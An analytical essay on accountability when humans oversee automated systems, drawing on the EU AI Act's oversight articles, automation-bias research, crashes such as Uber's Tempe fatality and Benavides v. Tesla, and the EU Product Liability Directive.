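Governments have tended to regulate the person at the controls. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compared US policy on autonomous weapons with US policy on automated vehicles. They read public documents from 2012 to 2018, starting with the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons and the Department of Transportation guidance on vehicles, then moving to the more detailed rules under each policy, such as military testing procedures and a selection of state vehicle laws. They distinguish direct control, in which a person operates the system or can override it, from indirect control through design. They studied only the written rules, so the survey does not show how well anyone followed them, and some of the relevant military rules are secret.

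They conclude that most states wrote requirements for manual control only, but they give no count. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their own review of state laws, which found four approaches. Some states, including New Jersey, did not specify whether an automated car needed a human driver. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over. California allowed an empty car if a remote operator monitored it. Other states, including Florida and Arizona, required no driver in the car. Some states also had design rules, such as requiring that a car without a driver be able to bring itself to a safe condition.

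A narrower version of the finding is more convincing. Where states regulated the human's role, they mostly required someone who could take the controls, and their design rules addressed the car's safety but not that person's ability to exercise good judgement. Illinois and Connecticut did not even specify which tasks the driver had to perform, or when. A comparable rule for the pump would require a nurse on the ward and a working button, but let the manufacturer decide whether the nurse's screen showed useful information. Many states have rewritten their laws since 2018, so the survey is better evidence of how legislators first approached the problem than of current law.

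The defence directive was more demanding on paper, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons explained that having an operator press a button was not enough, because an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little, if any, judgement. But Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance on how an operator should use the power to override. They also found that officials could waive both that power and the testing requirements for urgent military need, which left a legal review of the weapon as the only firm requirement.

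### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work towards to give the people around a system real control. A group of engineers, philosophers and designers, mostly at Delft University of Technology, derived the properties from the tracking and tracing conditions through structured brainstorming. They illustrated them with hypothetical cases of an automated car and a hiring tool, so the properties are design proposals without experimental support.

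One property is an explicit boundary around what the system ought to do, as well as what it can do. The pump shouldn't keep raising the blood pressure of a dying patient who has refused further treatment, even though it can. Another is that the human and the machine have compatible representations of the situation, including who is in charge. If the nurse silences an alarm believing that the pump will keep adjusting, but the pump has already switched to manual, nobody is managing the dose. A third is an explicit link between the system's actions and the human decisions behind them. The people making those decisions should know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators should be able to trace an injury back to the decisions that led to it, which requires good records.

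The property that matters most for accountability concerns the relationship between responsibility, authority and ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work by Flemisch and others on human-machine systems, and it amounts to a pair of inequalities:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for tasks she has the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks she is able to perform. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time, so a nurse is not able to supervise dosing if her screen shows the current dose but not the trend. If the hospital still holds her responsible for every dose, it can correct the mismatch by giving her a better screen and fewer patients, or by reducing her responsibility.

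Read literally, the inequalities would excuse too much. A drunk driver has very little ability to control her car, but nobody thinks this reduces her responsibility for a crash. "Ability" has to mean the ability a person would have had if she had prepared and behaved properly. A hospital could also satisfy the inequalities by making nobody responsible for anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the system's ability and authority trace back to the responsibilities of particular people, such as engineers, operators or managers. If the nurse could not have caught the sensor error, the next people to consider are the engineers who chose the sensor mounting and the manager who gave her eight patients.

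### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The aims do not include providing someone to blame, and the article imposes no duty on the overseer. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the manufacturer, can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user organisation to carry out, or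 do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do.

| Clause of paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that a misplaced sensor misleads the pump, and see the dose climbing |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Check the patient as well as the screen |
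| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Tell a proposed dose from one already running |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Set the dose by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar | Switch to a fixed dose without cutting off the drug |

Providers have to meet this list only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives them a lot of discretion. Clauses (d) and (e) cover vetoing, taking over and stopping, but none of the five clauses requires a human to approve an act in advance. A pump that changed the dose 120 times an hour without human approval could comply. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the overseer to react, although a nurse with three seconds to object could hardly oversee the pump effectively.

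Paragraph 5 does require prior approval in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide, since it covers the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

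The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which for the pump is the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This is close to the rule that responsibility should match ability and authority. However, a manager could easily treat time as an optional part of "support". The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If it has reason to think using the pump as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

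There is no obvious way to prove that oversight is effective. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For the pump, an inspector with a checklist would confirm that the stop button works and that the nurses have been trained. In an experiment, researchers could lower the bed in a simulated ward and count how many nurses noticed in time. The experiment would be far more informative, because overseers who meet every formal requirement often still miss errors.

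### When the duties apply, and to which products

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

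Older designs can remain exempt for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells a single unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could still buy a new pump of a 2028 model in 2035. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to pumps sold to some public hospitals.

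How the AI Act's duties apply to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the law governing that product. Medical device law is in Section A, so the Act applies directly alongside it. European device law puts pumps that adjust themselves from their own readings in its highest risk class and requires an outside body to assess them. Our pump would therefore be high-risk under the Act if its software counts as AI, which a simple feedback formula might not. The manufacturer would go through one assessment covering both laws. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where Section A product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then relax the matching parts of the AI Act. It can relax Article 14 but not Article 26.

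Section B includes the laws on vehicles, aircraft, marine equipment and railways, and Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to products in that section. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites Articles 102 to 109 of the Act, which require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for these sectors. Those articles have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for new vehicle rules. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved into Section B, the Commission's new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements the Commission must consider for vehicles include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the AI Act does not require a robotaxi company to assign competent overseers, though traffic law may.

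Medical devices may soon follow vehicles into Section B, a move the Commission proposed in December 2025 as part of a wider reform of device law. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, explains that AI devices would then no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. When the Omnibus left devices in Section A, Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, thought the choice of section made no difference to what developers must do. It reasoned that a move would have transferred the same requirements into device law, but that would be true only if the Commission wrote them in.

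RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. If the move to Section B becomes law, the AI Act will also no longer require the hospital to put a competent, trained and properly supported person in charge of the pump.

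## Holding people accountable for systems they cannot effectively control

A hospital can put a trained nurse in charge of an infusion pump and still leave her unable to prevent an overdose. If she then gets the blame, she has become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation. The term covers people who had only limited control over the system, whether or not anyone planned for them to take the blame.

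### How blame settles on the operator

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Their mistake made the accident much worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

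Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, but Elish accepts that the pilots at first had enough time to recover from the stall and should have known how. The crash is therefore better evidence that people overlook the other causes of an accident than that these pilots deserved no blame.

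Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents. A technician who typed commands too quickly could trigger a software fault, after which the screen indicated that the patient had received no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. People seem most likely to blame an operator soon after a dramatic accident that the operator appears to have had some chance of preventing. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often this happens.

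Experiments offer some support for her explanation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes one that used stories in which a human and an AI system together made money by hacking bank accounts. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more blameworthy, than an AI in the same role. The stories involved deliberate crime, so the result may not carry over to accidents, but it suggests that people would tend to blame the human more even if the human and the machine had contributed equally.

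### Autopilots in court

Aviation has the longest record of people being held responsible for automated vehicles. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced how American courts dealt with autopilots from the 1950s onwards. Courts mostly applied existing law to autopilots and left responsibility with the pilot and the airline, although Elish and Hwang had expected to find makers taking on more liability as autopilots did more of the flying. A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when the autopilot is flying it.

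A pilot could be held responsible for not using the autopilot. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The court held that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence and that the pilot had caused the crash by leaving it off. A manufacturer, however, could protect itself by putting a warning in the manual. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the claimants argued that the crew had unknowingly turned off the autopilot by knocking an unguarded switch. The court decided that the manual's warning about the switch counted as a kind of guard.

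The other cases Elish and Hwang describe are less one-sided. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction threw an aircraft into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. The appeal court required the airline to prove that it could not have known about the cause or prevented it. The aircraft manufacturer Piper lost a case in which there was good evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned. Such evidence rarely survives a crash, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants hardly ever win against autopilot makers.

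These are only a handful of cases, not a systematic count, and the defendants in the early ones were typically airlines, not pilots. So "punish the human" is an exaggeration for compensation, but it fits accident investigation better. Investigators attributed most American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error, a label that can hide a badly placed switch or a misleading display.

Certification rules also shape what counts as pilot error. For small aircraft, official guidance allows a pilot three seconds to respond after recognising an autopilot malfunction in a climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. An autopilot that leaves this much time meets the standard, and a slower response is likely to look like the pilot's error. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

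### Whether supervisors catch machine errors

Drivers can take back control of a car quickly on average. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. But a pedestrian's safety depends on how quickly the particular driver responds, not on the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at motorway speed to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Their response times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slower drivers were probably taking their time, so the results are better evidence of how much people vary than of how they would respond in an emergency.

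In those studies, the driver usually got a prompt. A car that does not detect its own mistake cannot give one, so the driver has to notice the problem herself. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Volunteers drove for about half an hour in a car whose driver assistance worked almost perfectly. The researchers had explained its limits and the drivers' duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Then a stationary car or a bag appeared in the lane and the system did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

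Clinicians also tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent, and the most experienced about 45 per cent. A good real system would make fewer errors, but that might well make its users less watchful.

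Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. They probably caught many of the errors, since accepting all of them would probably have lowered their scores much further. The trial was small and used written cases, and it didn't test how the same doctors would have done without training.

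In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared this kind of evidence with 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the software public bodies use in their decisions. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they make faulty software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. He proposed that, before adopting such software, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and then submit its plan to public review.

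To say that people cannot effectively control these systems is too strong as a general claim. In the track experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided a crash, and the best radiologists resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. Many organisations would pay for a check that caught half of a machine's errors. But that success rate is a poor basis for treating the person who missed the other half as the sole cause of the harm. Green's demand for evidence beforehand seems right, even where his conclusion is too sweeping.

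### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between labels, and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)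 that Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. As a result, Vasquez heard an alert about 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone for much of the trip. Investigators found that she was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video that would have shown drivers looking at their phones.

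Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced, without giving detailed reasons, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was the only person to face charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

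The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road. Prosecuting her was therefore defensible, although Elish discusses the case as a likely example of a moral crumple zone. It is harder to defend prosecuting only her, when Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and hardly ever checked how she was doing. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which suggests that the company could also have prevented the death.

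### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a civil case, a jury can divide the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, a Level 2 system that required him to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

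Angulo and the Benavides family argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee (凤凰网, 2026). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to roughly $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

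Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not customary in 2019, that buyers did not expect them, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps other crashes. The point about false alarms is reasonable. The point about custom is weaker, because since 2017 General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera. With a similar restriction, McGee would have had to drive the car himself on that road. He might still have reached for his phone, but with less reason to think the car would cope without him.

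The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still have only a third of the fault for a crash. The foundation also denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible, which is a better argument if the evidence supports it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut them to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

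If the division of fault stands, McGee will be held responsible for his carelessness and Tesla for its design, with neither excused by the other's fault. The criminal court in Arizona could not divide fault this way, because it could not convict Vasquez of part of an offence.

### Measuring the human's share

The Miami jury's percentages were a judgement about fault. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to calculate something more modest, which is how much of a system's behaviour comes from the human at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's causal responsibility as

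Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine end up taking together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the machine takes in, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once everything the machine measured, concluded and selected is known. The model allows no other source of noise inside the system, so this uncertainty must come from the human. A score of 0 means the machine fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is statistically independent of the machine.

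When a machine recommends and a human decides, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the recommendation and X is the human's decision. Suppose software recommends surgery for half of a hospital's patients and no surgery for the rest. A doctor follows the recommendations except in 5 per cent of cases, which she picks at random and reverses. Half of the patients still have surgery, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision 95 per cent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

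H(X | Y) = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she reverses 20 per cent of the recommendations, it rises to about 0.72.

The formula measures how independent the doctor's decisions are of the software, whether that independence comes from good judgement, bad judgement or none. She could get a perfect score by tossing a coin for every patient, since her decisions would then have nothing to do with the software, or with the patients. If she did the opposite of every recommendation, she would score 0, because the software would still determine what she did. She would also score 0 if she conscientiously examined every patient herself and found nothing to correct.

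Douer and Meyer exclude people who decide by coin toss from their main calculations by assuming a rational human who knows how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. Her share of responsibility then falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two kinds of case apart. The share is the same whether she has to approve each action or can only veto it, partly because the model ignores time, which matters a great deal to a nurse with twenty seconds to object.

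People do not use automated advice as well as an ideal decision maker would. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, with the help of a red or green light. When the students could barely tell the items apart and the light was accurate, the best strategy would have given them a responsibility score of 12 per cent. They scored 46 per cent because they kept relying on their own eyes, and they performed worse than if they had followed the light. A manager who used the score as a target would have counted this as a good result.

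The score is more useful as a warning when it is low. If a company says an operator is in control, but almost everything she does follows from the machine's output, somebody should check whether she could do otherwise. Douer and Meyer worry that calling such a person responsible exposes her to self-blame and unjustified liability. But the score is an average over many decisions, so a court cannot use it to divide the blame for one accident. It also suits systems that give recommendations better than it suits traffic, where people and machines move around each other. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops a different measure for such settings, based on how far one party's movements restrict what another can do.

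### Authority, information, time and competence

What a person could have done matters more for fairness than how often she disagreed with the machine. Adding competence to the authority, access, tools and time that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists gives a four-part test. It is fair to hold a person to account for failing to prevent a machine's harmful act only if all of these were true:

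1. She had the authority to stop or change the act, and working controls with which to do it.
2. She had the information that something was wrong, or could reasonably have obtained it.
3. She had time to notice the problem, understand it and respond.
4. She had the competence the task required, including training and recent practice.

Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, gives nearly the same list. He argues that oversight becomes meaningless when people lack time, training or authority, or cannot see what the system is doing, and that they then become liable by default without real control.

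Looking at a phone is no more of an excuse than being drunk. Vasquez had the authority to brake, could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen and, if the NTSB is right, probably had time to act. Her competence is more doubtful, since few people can watch a mostly reliable machine for hours without their attention drifting, but that does not excuse streaming a television programme. McGee meets all four conditions. The operators at Three Mile Island did not meet the condition on information. The pilots of Flight 447 had authority and several minutes to act, but they had bad information, because a warning sounded when they responded correctly, and two of them had spent most of their careers in aircraft that largely flew themselves.

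It is fair to hold someone accountable if she meets the conditions, but meeting them does not make it fair to hold only her accountable. If she does not meet one of them through no fault of her own, the engineers or managers who put her in that position should be held accountable instead, as with the pump's misplaced sensor.

Time and competence are the hardest conditions to prove, though they are the easiest to assume. A legal takeover period sets how long a driver is supposed to have, but it doesn't establish how long drivers need. Experiments with planted errors are better evidence. If an inexperienced radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion that four out of five of her peers would also have accepted, her hospital has much better reason to change how she works than to discipline her.

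## Manufacturers, operators and insurers as the accountable parties

If a nurse or driver could not have prevented a death, the obvious alternative is to hold the company that built or operated the machine accountable. Companies have long answered for contaminated food and faulty brakes in this way. But a firm that has no money, or that nobody can find, is no more use to a victim than the machine itself. To answer in place of a human controller, a company has to meet five conditions:

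1. It is identifiable beforehand, so that everyone knows before any accident which company will answer.
2. It is able to pay the people its machines injure.
3. It is able to correct the fault, by changing the machine or withdrawing it.
4. It is open to inspection, so that outsiders can obtain its records and question its staff.
5. It is open to punishment, beyond having to pay compensation.

Under the first condition, the company owes the whole explanation, so it is not split among forty employees who each owe a small part. Companies sometimes try to avoid this responsibility by blaming the software. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and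 awarded the customer C$812. The paper notes that the case was unusually simple, with one victim and one clear cause.

Lawmakers have four main instruments for securing these conditions, and none of them secures all five.

| Instrument | Identifiable beforehand | Able to pay | Able to correct | Open to inspection | Open to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Mostly: the maker, or its importer | Not guaranteed | Yes, and the maker has a reason to | Only once someone sues | No |
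| Compulsory insurance | Yes, through the policy | Yes, up to any limit | No, the insurer can only raise premiums | Only as far as the policy allows | No |
| Licensing | Yes | If the licence requires it | Yes, on the regulator's orders | Yes | Yes, by fines or loss of the licence |
| Corporate criminal offences | Often only after an investigation | Does not ensure it | Sometimes, by court order | Yes, through police powers | Yes |

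Licensing comes closest to ensuring that the accountable company has money and will open its records, because a regulator can refuse one that doesn't or won't. In Britain, the company responsible for a self-driving car will have to be of good repute and financial standing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. But a licence does not compensate anyone, and its value depends on the skill of the regulator's engineers.

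### Why the maker should bear the loss

Suppose the software in a car has a flaw that would cost €2 million to fix and causes €5 million of expected harm a year. If its 10,000 users bear the loss, each loses €500 a year on average. Each would pay €200 towards a repair, but none of them can change the software, and few know the flaw exists. If the maker bears the loss, it recovers the cost of the repair in less than five months.

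Bertolini (2020), a legal scholar writing for the European Parliament, generalized this reasoning by proposing strict liability for whichever party can best control and manage the risk. Without lawsuits, the car's price is unlikely to give the maker the same incentive, because most users don't know about the flaw and so won't pay less for the car, and the pedestrians it hits are not customers.

The result also depends on how often victims win. If they recover a fraction *p* of their losses, the maker expects to pay *p* × €5 million a year, so the repair pays for itself within a year only if *p* is above 0.4. If victims recover a quarter of their losses, the repair takes about 19 months to pay for itself, and a firm that plans to replace the model next year might not fix the flaw. Rules of evidence therefore affect how safe products are, as well as who gets compensation.

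Liability will not lead a company to make a repair that costs more than the damages it would save. Damages can be a poor measure of harm, especially when someone dies. In England, the law has in recent years set the award for parents' bereavement at about £15,000. A company that counted only damages would greatly undervalue a child's life, so a regulator still needs the power to order repairs.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

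The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the cutoff from 9 December to 8 December. Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having made no known public progress. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company.

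The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects in that code. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale because of their updates, their failure to supply necessary safety updates, or machine learning within their control.

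This is almost a direct reply to Matthias, who thought it unfair to hold makers responsible for machines that go on learning. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The executive in Matthias's adaptive lift example would still receive no compensation, because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. A maker also escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Makers of learning systems will surely try this defence, and it is hard to predict how courts will reconcile it with the preamble. Countries can abolish the defence for particular types of product, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that their draft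 laws already differ on it.

Suppose the infusion pump described earlier, sold in 2027, gives the woman in septic shock a fatal overdose because an assistant lowered her bed without moving the sensor. If her husband sues the maker, he must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused her death. The assistant's mistake does not by itself clear the maker, because makers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. A warning in the manual would not be enough to make an unsafe pump safe, although the American court in *Goldsmith* accepted a warning as a kind of guard for a switch.

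The husband first needs evidence. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as a chart of the dose climbing after the bed moved, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test reports and complaints from other hospitals. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends the hearing. It can also require the maker to present technical material in a form he can understand.

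The court must then presume that the pump was defective if any one of these is true:

- The maker failed to disclose the evidence.
- The husband shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing data log counts if the law required one.
- He shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If he establishes a defect and the death is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume causation too.

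The three presumptions may not help him, because the pump responded to a false reading as its designers intended. But the European Union added a further presumption for complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the death, depending on which he cannot prove. He does not have to explain how the software works to establish that difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

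If the husband wins, the maker cannot pay him less even if the assistant was also careless. The same rule would have changed the outcome in a case like *Benavides*, where the jury ordered Tesla to pay only its own share of the compensation. Under the Directive, a maker whose car was defective would owe the injured pedestrians the full amount and would have to pursue the driver for his share. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

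### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and some of their suppliers and sellers, but not a hospital that merely uses a pump badly. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims against providers or users of AI systems. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal's two main tools would have let courts order disclosure of technical documents, even before the victim sued, and presume causation once the victim had proved the other elements of the claim. For lower-risk systems, courts could have presumed causation only if proving it was excessively difficult.

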